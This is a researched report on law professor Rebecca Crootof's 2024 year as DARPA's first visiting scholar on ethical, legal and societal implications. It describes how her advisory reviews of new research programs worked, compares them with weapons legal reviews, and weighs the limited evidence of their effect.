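# Rebecca Crootof as DARPA's first visiting scholar on ethical, legal and societal implications

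## Why DARPA created the post and how Crootof came to it

Rebecca Crootof is an American law professor who writes about new weapons and the law of war. In 2024 she spent a year at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, as its first visiting scholar on the ethical, legal and societal implications (ELSI) of new technology. ELSI refers to a technology's effects beyond its technical performance. Crootof's job was to get DARPA's staff to think about these effects while a research program was still being planned. Most public information about that year comes from Crootof or DARPA, and outsiders have checked little of it.

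### How DARPA chooses its research

The Department of Defense created DARPA in 1958, partly in response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik. The agency has no laboratories and pays companies, universities and other teams, which it calls performers, to do the research. It does not field weapons itself. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), DARPA had a budget of $3.5 billion in 2021 and more than 200 government employees, about 100 of them program managers. The program managers work in six technical offices, covering subjects from biology and microchips to aircraft and ships, and start about 50 new programs a year.

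A DARPA program manager thinks up a program, sets its goals and chooses who gets funding. In *Front- and Back-End Accountability for Military AI* (2024), an essay she wrote in a personal capacity a few months into the post, Crootof stressed the importance of individual managers' choices, including which designs go forward and which DARPA drops. The office director and the head of DARPA must approve a program, but managers, unlike their counterparts at the National Science Foundation, need not submit proposals to peer review.

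DARPA's managers don't stay long, either. Crootof gives the usual term as two years, sometimes extended to four. The Congressional Research Service gives three to five years, and reports DARPA's estimate that a quarter of its managers leave each year. DARPA likes the turnover because new people bring fresh ideas and work to a deadline, while critics complain that the agency loses what its staff have learned. The turnover also makes it harder to teach the staff a new habit, since many of them are new every year.

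Before a program can start, its manager has to answer the Heilmeier Catechism, eight questions drawn up by George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977. In DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism*, they cover what the manager is trying to do (in plain words), how people do it today, what is new in the approach, who cares and what difference success would make, the risks, the cost, the time needed, and the "exams" that will show whether the work is succeeding.

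None of the eight questions mentions ethics or law. "What are the risks?" could cover both, but a manager can answer it without addressing either. Crootof's example is a silent submarine drive that pushes seawater with magnets. On a narrow reading, the risks are that the program fails, perhaps because nobody can make the magnetic field strong enough or because the electrodes corrode too fast. On a broad reading, the manager assumes that the drive works and asks what else it will do. The manager would then ask how far the field reaches and whether it could set off mines or disturb whale song and fish migration.

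DARPA does have such a program, and by Crootof's account its manager had identified the environmental question and planned research on it before she arrived. So some managers were already taking a broad view of such questions. She described her job as making explicit what people at DARPA were doing implicitly. That is a fairly modest aim, and it leaves open how many other managers were considering such questions at all.

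### Ethics advice before 2024

The idea of attaching ethics research to a big science project came from the Human Genome Project, the international effort to map human DNA. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) traces it to an October 1988 press conference where James Watson, the project's first director at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), announced that part of the budget would go to studying the project's effects on society. The share began at 3% of the NIH genome center's budget and soon rose to 5%, which Congress made a legal minimum in 1993. Funders in the United States and abroad copied the model, though *From reading to writing genomes* notes that it has drawn frequent criticism.

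One recurring complaint was that the ethics program lacked independence, because its money came from the science it examined. In 1996 Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed a planned anthology on behavioral genetics, and Lori Andrews, the law professor who chaired the program's working group, resigned over what she saw as interference. Collins denied silencing the group but said its autonomy had to have limits because it was not a free-standing commission. Dolan and colleagues still consider it an open question whether such an arrangement can serve the public interest. DARPA's visiting scholar would be closer to the science than Andrews was, working inside the agency on programs its own managers wanted to launch.

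DARPA had its own reasons to take an interest in the ethical, legal and societal implications of its work. In 2003 Congress restricted funds for Total Information Awareness, a DARPA plan to search a huge database for traces of terrorists, after civil-liberties groups and some members of Congress attacked it as an invasion of privacy. Another project, the Policy Analysis Market, aimed to forecast political events by letting people trade on them. The method had some scientific support, but the public objected that it might give someone a financial motive for terrorism, and the project ended before researchers had explored the method properly.

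In 2010 DARPA asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, for a framework for handling such questions. The resulting report, *Emerging and Readily Available Technologies and National Security* (2014), explains that the framework could not simply borrow from civilian ethics. Civilian researchers normally try to avoid harm, but some military research is meant to cause it, and for that research the ethical question is which harm is unnecessary.

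In the closing chapter, *Findings and Recommendations*, the committee urged agencies to make a named official or office accountable for ELSI and to screen every proposed project, classified or not. Projects that raised concerns would get a closer review, and the agency would monitor all projects for unexpected problems, because the committee thought the issues were very hard to predict at the start. It also wanted the process to place little burden on program managers, and it worried that a well-meant policy would become a mere checklist.

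By 2021, DARPA's arrangements for handling ethical, legal and societal implications (ELSI) were patchy. The Congressional Research Service describes one firm requirement, that managers in neuroscience bring in an independent ELSI panel at the start of a project. Other programs made their own arrangements. Safe Genes, a program on countering the misuse of gene editing, brought people together to write a code of ethics for research on gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population. A program on robots and drones for urban reconnaissance held regular meetings with an ELSI working group.

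The best-documented complaint from this period is about Insect Allies, a program to protect crops by using insects to carry modified viruses to them. In October 2018 a group of scientists and lawyers argued in the journal *Science* that the work could easily look like the development of a biological weapon, which would breach an international treaty if that were its purpose. They also said there had been too little discussion of the practical and regulatory obstacles to the farming benefits. DARPA answered that the aim was to protect the food supply, that all tests would take place in secure greenhouses, and that it had planned for regulatory approval from the start. The dispute shows that thinking about regulation internally had not been enough to persuade outsiders of a program's purpose, though it doesn't show that DARPA had ignored the issue.

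The broader charge that DARPA's freedom breeds carelessness has less support. *Does DARPA's Legal Structure Lead to Ethical Lapses?*, a 2022 essay in The Regulatory Review, raises it but wrongly describes DARPA as an independent agency whose head the President can hardly remove; DARPA is part of the Defense Department. The essay and the congressional briefing both rely on the same journalist, Jeffrey Mervis of *Science*, for the critics' view, so they hardly count as two separate sources.

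### The request and the advertisement of 2023

On May 12, 2023, DARPA asked outsiders for advice in *Ethical, Legal, and Societal Implications (ELSI) of Emerging Technologies RFI* (2023), a request for information (DARPA-SN-23-68) with no contract attached. Respondents had four weeks to submit up to four pages. The eight topics included frameworks for judging risk, ways to move an existing ELSI process into a new technical field, the fair sharing of benefits and burdens, and the special problems of military technology that civilians or people outside the United States might later use. DARPA planned to use the responses for a possible workshop and did not promise to reply.

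The Institute for Progress, a think tank on science and innovation policy, sent two responses on June 9, the deadline. One, *How DARPA Can Anticipate Downside Risk* (2023), proposed that DARPA first consult widely to find a program's risks and then have forecasters estimate how likely an adversary was to steal, copy or misuse the technology within a given time, and how bad the result would be. They would practice on short-term questions so that DARPA could see who was accurate. The think tank cited evidence that a single hour of training improves forecasting accuracy by about 14% over a year.

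The institute was wary of leaving the job to program managers, who might feel pressure to play down the risks of projects they were championing. That objection applies to any ELSI process that depends on a manager's cooperation, whether or not it uses numbers. The institute also wanted DARPA to add questions to Heilmeier's list, such as how quickly an adversary could develop the same technology.

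The Institute for Progress' *How DARPA Can Proactively Shape Emerging Technologies* (2023) began with a different concern. DARPA has less control over where AI and biotechnology go than it had over, say, stealth aircraft, because private companies now do much of the leading work and their products are cheap to copy. The institute advised DARPA to pay for safeguards that competing firms neglect, offer prizes jointly with other agencies or companies, and help firms adopt protections that already exist. One of its examples was screening orders for synthetic DNA, which many suppliers do voluntarily but inconsistently.

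None of this can have led DARPA to create the visiting scholar's post, because the agency had already advertised it. Applications closed on June 2, a week before the responses were due. At most, the outside advice could have influenced the scholar's later work. The questions Crootof published in April 2024 include how people might misuse a technology or turn it into a weapon. This is close to the institute's longer Heilmeier list, but she didn't ask for probabilities. The likeness may well be a coincidence, since anyone drawing up such a list would probably think of misuse.

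DARPA's advertisement, *Visiting Scholar Ethical, Legal, and Societal Implications*, described the post as a one-year pilot for a mid-career professional. The job was full time and in person in Arlington, Virginia, and required US citizenship and a security clearance. The scholar would advise on programs as managers developed them, do independent research, and have a chance to influence how DARPA organized its ELSI work. The advertisement did not offer any power to approve or stop programs. With about 50 new programs a year, a single scholar would face roughly one a week.

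### The appointment

DARPA gave the post to Crootof, who began around the start of 2024. Her faculty profile at the University of Richmond School of Law lists a second title for that year, Special Assistant to the Director, which suggests that she worked near the top of the agency rather than in one of its six technical offices. Crootof says the director at the time, Stefanie Tompkins, called 2024 the "Year of ELSI".

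Tompkins gave her reasons at an event in July 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA moves to mitigate possible unintended consequences of AI* (2024). She said the builders of ARPANET, the DARPA network that grew into the internet, foresaw many developments, including online gaming, but never imagined social media. She wanted DARPA's programs to produce the information policymakers need, since without it they are left with crude choices: "You're enjoying it, or maybe banning it."

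DARPA made a broader case publicly in *Discussing ethical, legal, and societal implication considerations* (2024), its announcement of a podcast episode that introduced Crootof. The agency argued that ELSI work improves research by bringing unknowns to light and can widen the range of uses for a technology. Crootof saw the position as a sign that DARPA felt a moral obligation, since no law made it liable for its design choices.

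These explanations come from people with a stake in the post, and nobody outside DARPA has published an account of how the decision was made. The older record partly supports them. DARPA went to the National Academies in 2010, long before the current interest in AI, so DefenseScoop's description of the initiative as one about AI is too narrow. The 2024 post was new in giving one person the job of raising these questions across the whole agency.

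### Crootof's career before DARPA

Crootof majored in English and minored in mathematics at Pomona College in California. She then earned a law degree and a doctorate at Yale Law School, where she was in the first class to receive PhDs in law in the United States. Her dissertation was about how new technology changes international law. After clerking for two federal judges, she ran Yale's Information Society Project, a research center on law and technology, from 2016 to 2019 and then joined the law faculty at the University of Richmond.

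Her research covers technology law, international law and torts, the branch of law that decides who pays when one party injures another. By 2015 she was writing about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. She is known for proposing "war torts", under which states would have to pay for civilian harm they cause in war even when nobody has committed a crime.

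DARPA had advertised for someone in "the ethics of emerging technology (or related field)", and Crootof came from a related field, law. In a July 2024 podcast interview, Frazier, Crootof and Patja's *Rebecca Crootof on AI, DARPA, and the ELSI Framework* (2024), she called law her comfort zone and was hesitant about arguing over morality. She also admitted, with some embarrassment, that she had not known the acronym ELSI until shortly before she applied, although she thought her work had dealt with such issues for about a decade.

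She had, however, been a legal and ethical consultant since 2018 to the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the Pentagon. She had also already advised one DARPA program, as a member of what she told Frazier she "would now call" an ELSI working group.

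## How the review of a new program worked

Crootof's main creation at DARPA was the ELSI assessment, a recorded conversation in which an adviser and a program's team discuss the program's possible effects. Most public information about it comes from her April 2024 essay and her interview with Frazier that July, both given while she was still developing it. In the essay, she wrote that program managers "will be able to" consult advisers. In the interview, she described a conversation for every program in formation, though she also said the practice was still "becoming common".

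Neither account describes a real assessment from start to finish. Six months into the job, Crootof had spent most of her time on predecisional programs, which DARPA has not yet approved and does not discuss in public. Her examples are mostly hypothetical or come from programs that began before she arrived.

### The conversation, step by step

Crootof wanted each program to have an assessment at a set point in its formation, while the manager was still working out its goals and tests. Each of DARPA's six technical offices develops programs in its own way, so that point varied, and in July she was still finding out where the conversation fitted best in each. People also came to her informally. Some wanted to talk over an early idea, and others were running a program that was, in her example, 95% complete when a problem came up.

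The program team took part in the review, and either Crootof or an outside expert advised them. She thought an outsider who knew the field was ideal, because DARPA's work ranges far beyond her own expertise. She had trained a number of people for the role. DARPA's *Visiting Scholar*, the job description for her successor, mentions "ELSI Advisors" and an "ELSI Facilitator", so the agency expected several people to do this work. Crootof did not say who picked each program's adviser, which matters because if managers chose, they might pick someone agreeable.

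Crootof told Frazier and colleagues that the adviser first had to understand the problem and the technical approaches the team was considering. They then discussed what might come up during the program. If the research used animals, the team would have to follow the rules on animal research from the start. If the team was developing a wearable medical device, it would eventually need approval from the Food and Drug Administration, and it would be better to plan for that early than to discover the requirements after building a working prototype.

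Next, everyone assumed that the program met all its technical goals and that someone used the result. For the near term, they tried to identify who would deploy the technology, who would operate it and whom it would affect, including whole industries. For the long term, they considered how it might change military strategy, what countermeasures it might prompt, and what supplies and training it would require.

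The adviser and the team then drew up recommendations. Some were to consult DARPA's privacy and security staff, or its general counsel for help with a legal distinction. Others were to change the program by adding a new measure of success, working with different partners, or setting up a workshop or standing working group for people the technology would affect. The measures of success probably matter most, because researchers work to meet them. Crootof gave the example of a technology that could benefit many people. DARPA could make a low price one of the program's goals, and the researchers would design with that in mind.

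### The questions

Crootof's essay lists questions for these conversations. They cover much that a manager could leave out when answering "What are the risks?" in the Heilmeier Catechism. Some are about use: what the technology is for, what else it might make possible, and what training, expertise or infrastructure people would need to use it well.

The adviser also asks what could go wrong, by accident or on purpose: sources of error and malfunction, vulnerabilities, foreseeable misuse, and ways to turn the technology into a weapon. The last question is relevant even at a military agency because many DARPA programs don't set out to make weapons (Crootof mentioned smart bandages and dehydrated blood). In the interview, she added questions about who might feel threatened by a technology and who might want access to it.

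The list also includes the question of who would benefit and who would bear the risks, since these may be different people. It covers the benefits and risks of creating the technology and of not creating it, and whether they are marginal compared with what existing technology already allows. Crootof noted that the answer could depend on which existing technology is used for comparison. A small surveillance drone, for instance, adds a lot to what a soldier can see with binoculars, but perhaps very little to what other drones can see.

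Finally, the adviser and the team sort the issues by when they would arise and decide what to do about them. They might add research to answer an open question, encourage a good use or constrain a bad one. The list has no scoring system and sets no level of risk at which a manager should change course. That makes it flexible enough for programs on subjects as different as bandages and microchips, but two advisers could use the same list and reach opposite recommendations.

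### An example: the magnetic submarine drive

Principles of Undersea Magnetohydrodynamic Pumps (PUMP), the program on a silent submarine drive, shows how such questions can change a research plan. The drive passes an electric current through seawater in a strong magnetic field, and the resulting force pushes the water backward and the vessel forward without a noisy propeller.

DARPA's call for proposals, *Principles of Undersea Magnetohydrodynamic Pumps (PUMP)* (2023), explains why such drives are not yet practical. The most efficient one anyone had tested, on the ship Yamato-1 in 1992, was about 30% efficient, compared with 70% to 90% for an ordinary pump. Its thrusters made up roughly 100 of the ship's 185 tons. Magnets have since improved from about 4 tesla to 20 tesla, partly because of investment in fusion energy. The electrodes that carry the current are still a problem because they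 corrode in seawater.

DARPA set its targets accordingly. The electrodes had to lose less than 5% of their mass a year, and a small prototype had to produce more than 100 newtons of thrust at over 70% efficiency, with a design that engineers could scale up to 250,000 newtons for a submarine. These targets deal with the narrow risk that the drive won't work, and none concerns its effect on the surrounding sea. In the call's technical description, "environmental challenges" means the damage that seawater does to the electrodes.

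An ELSI discussion would start by assuming that the electrodes last. The submarine might then carry magnets far stronger than the Yamato-1's, and the team would need to know whether the field reaches far enough beyond the hull to affect mines and sea life. Discussion alone can't answer that, so Crootof's solution was to add measurements of the field and its effects to the program plan. If the field turned out to be a problem, designers could try to contain it while the drive was still fairly easy to change.

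PUMP's manager had planned such research before Crootof arrived, so the program is a good illustration of the thinking she wanted to spread but not evidence that the assessment worked. Crootof does not describe the plan in detail. The published targets do not cover this research, so a performer could meet all of them without learning anything about whales.

Her example leaves out other questions. Quieter submarines would worry other navies, which might then look for new ways to find them. The call describes the chlorine bubbles that can collect at one of the electrodes as a source of lost efficiency, but an adviser might ask where the chlorine goes. These questions may become more pressing if the technology works. HRL Laboratories' *HRL Advances Quiet Undersea Propulsion Innovation* announced in April 2025 that the company, one of PUMP's performers, had demonstrated a proof of concept.

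### Could the review ask whether to start at all?

In the July interview, Frazier brought up OPTIMA (Optimum Processing Technology Inside Memory Arrays), a $78 million DARPA program to develop chips that run AI more efficiently. Frazier pointed out that some people think expanding AI capacity is risky in itself, and that China or Russia might see the program as part of an arms race. He asked whether the ELSI review came early enough to cover whether DARPA should start such a program, or only after DARPA had decided to.

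Crootof said it was both, though she objected to the fatalism of the question. She would ask about the program's benefits and risks, and then about its marginal benefits and risks compared with work already going on elsewhere. If private companies would produce such a chip in five years anyway, and DARPA's money would bring it forward by two, the marginal benefits and risks are those of having the chip two years early. Most of the good and bad that efficient AI chips might do would happen either way, so the comparison excludes it.

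She did not work through the test for OPTIMA. She said that chips that use less power and give off less heat could enable new capabilities "in all sorts of directions". She compared advances in AI to a knife, which is made to cut flesh but may or may not be a weapon. Asked how adversaries might see the program, she replied that one also had to consider the consequences of not doing the work.

That is a fair point, but it doesn't really address the worry about an arms race. In a race, each side can often say truthfully that its next step adds little, because somebody else would take it anyway. If everyone reasons this way, they all keep going, even if they would all rather stop. The comparison can also leave out how other governments react. A chip program at the Pentagon's research agency may alarm Beijing more than the same work at a private company would.

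An adviser could count that reaction among the marginal risks, as Crootof's question about who would feel threatened suggests. But she did not say how much weight to give it, and no adviser at DARPA could have arranged for the other side to slow down too.

The review could, in principle, lead DARPA to abandon a program. Crootof wrote in April that identifying harmful uses "might scuttle a program" or lead the team to pursue a similar goal by other means. She doesn't name a program that DARPA dropped for this reason in either of her accounts. Outsiders would probably not have heard of one, because DARPA would have dropped it before announcing it.

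### Advice without a veto

Crootof could not make that decision. Neither account says that the adviser has a vote or that managers must follow the recommendations. The advertisement for her post and the job description for her successor do not mention approving or stopping programs.

Managers may have found it easier to talk to Crootof because she had no veto. She did not want to be "the fun police", and she reported that when she raised an issue, managers tended either to explain what they were already doing about it or to start taking notes. This is encouraging, but it is her own impression of colleagues she was still working with, and a manager who planned to ignore her advice had no reason to tell her.

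DARPA's control is also limited, because it does not decide how the military uses what it develops. Crootof said the agency could identify kinds of misuse, recommend rules of engagement, and build in ways to record an operator's decisions. The military could still ignore the recommendations.

Crootof feared that the assessment would become a formality. If people came to think ELSI meant having one conversation and filling out a worksheet, she told Frazier, "that would be a failure." The National Academies had worried about much the same thing a decade earlier.

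Her remedy was to ask the questions "early and often", because a program's implications change as the research goes on, for instance when something works in a different form than the team had imagined. She also wanted everyone to ask them, including the technical experts, the assistants and the performers, because different people notice different problems. She likened this to the Swiss cheese model of accident prevention, in which every safeguard has holes, like a slice of cheese, but several together stop more accidents than one.

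In practice, only the "early" part had a standard procedure. Crootof described one regular assessment during a program's formation, and later conversations seem to have happened only when somebody asked for one. DARPA could have required another assessment whenever a program moved to a new phase, which would have fitted her aim but could also have produced more worksheets.

### How it differs from a legal review of weapons

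Some of the other ways militaries check new weapons carry the authority that Crootof's assessment lacked. The best known is the review required by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of victims of war. A country that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, so the treaty does not oblige the country to conduct these reviews.

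*Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) distinguishes the Pentagon's own reviews from one another. Since 1974 the Pentagon has had a policy of reviewing weapons under the law of war, and its Directive 5000.01 now requires such reviews. The reviewers ask whether anyone could use the weapon lawfully.

Autonomous weapons may need another review under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which requires senior officials to approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless it is exempt. The weapon may need approval again if its algorithms, targets or operating environment later change substantially.

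| Review | When it happens | What it asks | Whether it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELSI assessment | While a manager is designing a research program | What effects could the program have, and on whom? | No, it produces advice |
| Article 36 | During the study, development, acquisition or adoption of a weapon | Would international law prohibit its use in some or all circumstances? | The review is a treaty duty for countries that have joined the protocol |
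| US law-of-war review | Before the Pentagon acquires a weapon | Could anyone use it lawfully? | Yes, under Pentagon policy |
| Directive 3000.09 | Before formal development and again before fielding | Does the autonomous weapon meet Pentagon policy? | Yes, unless the weapon is exempt |

Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Outsiders have a hard time judging how well the reviews work because the Pentagon would not say which weapons had been reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

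The directive may soon change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. In a letter a week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing or left less room for human judgment over the use of force.

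The deadline fell in early September. On September 23 Wood and Hamilton still described the two-stage review as current, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement by early December. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones and robots. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports a target of October 1, 2027 for the command's initial operations.

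Even a strict weapons review would miss much of what Crootof wanted DARPA to discuss. A weapons lawyer needs a weapon to examine, but PUMP is developing a pump and OPTIMA a chip. A weapon that passes legal review can still be cheap enough for criminals to copy, or lead a rival to build something worse.

Legal reviewers also have reasons to start earlier. Wood and Hamilton argue that if a review of an AI-based weapon begins only when the weapon is ready to deploy, fixing any defect it finds requires costly changes to everything built on it. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defense companies, for the companies to consult when they wish. This is close to Crootof's "early and often", although their main aim is to get weapons approved faster. Like Crootof, these advisers would have no veto, but a company would have good reason to listen to them because it would know that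 a binding review was coming. DARPA managers faced no comparable review if they ignored advice about whales or an arms race.

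## What the reviews changed, and what became of the post

Crootof argues that thinking about a technology's wider effects improves it without slowing its development. Her best evidence predates the visiting scholar's post and comes from programs that had their own advisers, above all Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy (URSA), the drone and robot program with an ELSI working group.

### URSA and its advisers

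DARPA wanted URSA to help soldiers in cities tell who was a threat. Philip Root, the Army officer who managed the program, described its drones in Defense One's *Here's the Key Innovation in DARPA AI Project* (2019). When a drone spotted an unknown person, it would swoop in with a message, such as an instruction to turn north, and watch the response, perhaps several times. It would then send the video, the location and a record of the responses to a human, who would help decide what to do.

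Root consulted ethicists before DARPA had any companies under contract. He told Federal Computer Week (2019) that a panel of lawyers, ethicists, philosophers and academics met every three months and gave written technical guidance. Root described a range of possible harm, from a simple message to warning shots, which he hoped would never be necessary.

One of the advisers, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, was comfortable with automation that gives people facts but less so with automation that makes judgments. For example, a soldier whose screen shows that a man ignored two instructions to turn still has to work out why, and may consider that the man is deaf or frightened. The soldier may not consider those explanations if the screen labels the man a threat.

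Daniels and Williams worked on URSA's ethics at the Institute for Defense Analyses with DARPA funding. *Day Zero Ethics for Military AI* (Daniels and Williams, 2020) gives an example of how law can change a design. International humanitarian law requires soldiers to treat a person of unknown status as a civilian. A system that cannot determine someone's status must therefore check with its operator before doing anything that might cause disproportionate harm, and the engineers have to leave the operator enough time to answer. Daniels and Williams also noted a lack of research on how reliably AI can recognize certain kinds of human behavior in images, a serious gap for URSA, which judges people partly by how they react to a drone.

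According to Crootof, the working group recommended making the system more explainable and transparent, and its interface more intuitive and less likely to bias the operator. The designers welcomed much of this as "simply good engineering". They changed their designs to give operators more information and more options, which made some accidents less likely.

This advice was fairly easy to like, because engineers want a clear interface anyway. Crootof gives no example of how the designers reacted to advice that meant dropping a feature or accepting worse performance, which would be more telling. Daniels and Williams were also less sure than she was that ethics analysis added no burden. They wrote that it could "create new costs for developers", though they expected it to save trouble in later reviews, such as those under Directive 3000.09.

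### The abandoned comparison

In her interview with Frazier and colleagues, Crootof made a stronger claim about the one DARPA program she had advised before 2024. She said DARPA had planned, without the working group's knowledge, to compare a track that used the group's advice with one that didn't. But the performers called the group's recommendations good engineering and tended to want them, so DARPA gave up the comparison. She said the team that adopted the most recommendations was the only one to meet every technical target and go on to the next phase, and that the program stayed on schedule.

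She did not name the program. It was probably URSA, because she had consulted since 2018 for the institute where Daniels and Williams worked, and she used the phrase "good engineering" in both accounts. But her essay discusses URSA without mentioning a comparison, and no source confirms that she meant URSA.

In July 2024 Crootof thought DARPA was going to release a podcast in which the performers would talk about the advice. DARPA's episode covering URSA had already come out in May, and the episode that followed in October, *When Should Machines Decide?*, featured performers and ELSI advisers from a different program, In the Moment. The timing suggests that she meant a program other than URSA, though she may not have known that the May episode was out.

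Whichever program it was, the result can't show that the advice caused the success. DARPA let every team use the advice, so it had no group without it for comparison. It could only compare teams that had chosen how much advice to take, and strong teams may be better at taking advice. A strong team might have more engineers to spare for redesigning an interface, for instance, and would probably have met the targets anyway.

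There were also very few teams, at least if the program was URSA. *Can battlefield drones spot threats to troops?* (Williams, 2019) lists Draper Laboratory, Scientific Systems, SRI International and Soar Technology as the four companies in its first phase. If the advice made no difference and one of the four succeeded, there would still be a one-in-four chance that it was the team that had adopted the advice most keenly.

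The point about the schedule is even weaker, because a program can finish on time when its manager has allowed time for the advice, and Root had brought in URSA's ethicists before the technical work began. Crootof's story is at most evidence that an ELSI group doesn't have to delay a program.

A system could also meet its technical targets and still cause harm. For URSA's trials, the contractor Ravenswood Solutions recruited 150 role players, some acting as hostile and some not, to react to the system's messages. DARPA could have used a trial like that to test the advice directly, by having operators use the old and new interfaces on similar scenes and counting how often they mistook a harmless person for a threat with each.

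### Programs with an ethical or social aim

Crootof also pointed to programs that, in her view, existed entirely to address an ELSI concern. These are better evidence of DARPA's interests than of her influence, because most or all of them had begun before she could have affected them.

Safe Genes, the program on countering the misuse of gene editing, was under way by 2017 and has the clearest published output. DARPA's *Taking a deeper dive into ELSI implications of new technologies and capabilities* (2024) links to codes for gene drive research in *Science* and *The CRISPR Journal*, an introduction to gene drives for lay readers, and a classification of ways to engage local communities. The codes can influence researchers DARPA never funded, but publication alone doesn't show that those researchers follow them.

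Intrinsic Cognitive Security (ICS) deals with augmented reality, in which a headset lays information over what the wearer sees. Such a device might help a pilot recognize a hospital and avoid bombing it. An attacker could corrupt its data, making the pilot more likely to hit the wrong target, or manipulate the display to make the wearer sick. ICS researchers are looking for protections to build in before the industry settles on insecure designs, as it did with internet-connected household devices.

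Crootof told Frazier that ICS was "off to the races" before she arrived. When she told its manager that it was an ELSI program, he said he had never thought of it that way. She also applied the label to research on cybersecurity and on reducing waste from microchips and fertilizer. Under a definition that broad, DARPA would have plenty of ELSI programs even without an ELSI scholar.

Friction for Accountability in Conversational Transactions (FACT) aims to counter people's tendency to trust what a chatbot tells them by adding "speed bumps" that make users stop and think. These are hard to design because users who find the interruptions annoying will go back to a chatbot without them. In July 2024 Crootof said the researchers did not yet have an answer to this problem. She had already described the program in print in April, so its planning probably began before she joined DARPA.

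In the Moment (ITM) addresses nearly the opposite problem, whether people become more willing to let an AI make decisions if it shares their values. The test case is battlefield triage, where someone must quickly decide which of the wounded to treat first and even experts disagree. The researchers try to identify the attributes of trusted human decision-makers, express them in a form a computer can use, and measure how closely an algorithm matches a given person.

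A close match could be useful when there is no single right answer. But willingness to trust a system is a poor measure of whether it deserves trust, which is the concern behind FACT. A medic might hand decisions to an algorithm that makes the same mistakes as the medic. DARPA described ITM as a current program in May 2024, only months after Crootof started, so she is very unlikely to have prompted it.

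The most ambitious of the group is Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV), named after the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov. DARPA wants benchmarks for how well an autonomous system can behave ethically in military situations. In its call for proposals, it asked researchers to break ethical values down into parts, find practical ways to evaluate them and quantify the results. ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Launches Ethics Program for Autonomous Systems* lists seven contract recipients, including Lockheed Martin, Kitware and the University of New South Wales. They are to build prototype simulations that generate ethical scenarios for testing. Researchers at Arizona State University are working with the New South Wales team under a multiyear contract, according to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness*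 (2025).

Crootof hoped the program would give engineers, officials and campaigners a common language. If everyone knew what "Traceable Readiness Level 5" meant, they could argue about whether a weapon should have to reach it and write the requirement into regulations. A common language seems likely to help, since people who disagree about autonomous weapons often have different machines in mind.

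A lot depends on what goes into the score, though. DARPA treats following the commander's intent as a key part of the program, and a machine could perfectly follow the intent of a bad commander. People might also cite a high score on a limited set of simulated scenarios as a reason to give the machine more authority in situations that nobody simulated. DARPA set up an ELSI advisory group for ASIMOV that could raise such problems.

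ASIMOV is the program closest in time to Crootof's arrival. Proposals were due on March 28, 2024, about three months after she started, so its manager must have done most of the planning before she arrived. She could have influenced the advisers' work later, but she doesn't claim credit for the program in her essay or her interview.

### What outsiders can't check

Crootof's influence is harder to trace than the URSA group's because much of her work was on predecisional programs. DARPA has presumably announced some of them since, but outsiders can't tell from an announcement which targets or safeguards came from an ELSI assessment and which the manager would have included anyway. No public evaluation of the assessments has turned up.

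DARPA could have evaluated the assessments. If they had included short-term forecasts like those the Institute for Progress proposed, DARPA would have learned fairly quickly whether its advisers were any good at foreseeing problems. It could also have introduced the assessments in three of its six technical offices first and compared the programs that followed. This comparison would have been rough, because the offices differ a lot and some results would take years, but it would still have been better than the one DARPA abandoned.

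DARPA is willing to run experiments on its own management. In 2026 it had one comparing a program manager's judgment with the work of a team of experts using AI, Zoldi reports in *Is Your Tech Vision Crazy Enough?*. Congress could also ask for an evaluation. In 2021 the Congressional Research Service listed, among the issues Congress might take up, how DARPA brings ethical, legal and social considerations into its projects.

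### The post after 2024

DARPA was looking for a second scholar before Crootof had finished her first six months. Applications closed on June 3, 2024, for a one-year term starting that December or in January 2025. The new advertisement was much like the first, except that DARPA now wrote that all its programs, not just "many", raise ELSI questions. DARPA also mentioned advisers and a facilitator, so on paper the work no longer depended on one person.

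An advertisement from the contractor SPA also points to a larger operation. It sought someone to help DARPA's "ELSI Team", which worked across all the technical offices, by reading up on policy, planning workshops and connecting program managers who had similar ELSI work. The position required a bachelor's degree and two years' experience, so it was a support job for the advisers and managers rather than a post for another senior scholar. The advertisement is undated, but it mentions the Pentagon's 14 critical technology areas, which officials later cut to six.

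In July 2024 Crootof said that DARPA was interviewing candidates for 2025, and she hoped there would be scholars in 2026 and 2027 as well. She expected her successor to keep some of her practices, scrap others and try things she had never thought of. No named successor for 2025 or later has turned up.

Stephen Winchell, a physicist who had led work on AI and autonomy at another Pentagon office, has since become DARPA's director, taking over on May 20, 2025. In announcing his appointment, DARPA (2025) quoted him praising the agency's speed and its "willingness to embrace risk", and did not mention ELSI. This emphasis differs from that of Tompkins and her "Year of ELSI", but a new director's first statement is weak evidence of a change in policy.

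Winchell's talk at an intelligence conference in May 2026 is slightly better evidence. By Zoldi's account, he said every proposal must answer four questions, each a version of one on Heilmeier's list. He left out the questions about who cares and what the risks are, the two that Crootof had used to start talking about wider effects. He may only have been shortening the list for an audience, since DARPA's website still gives the number as eight.

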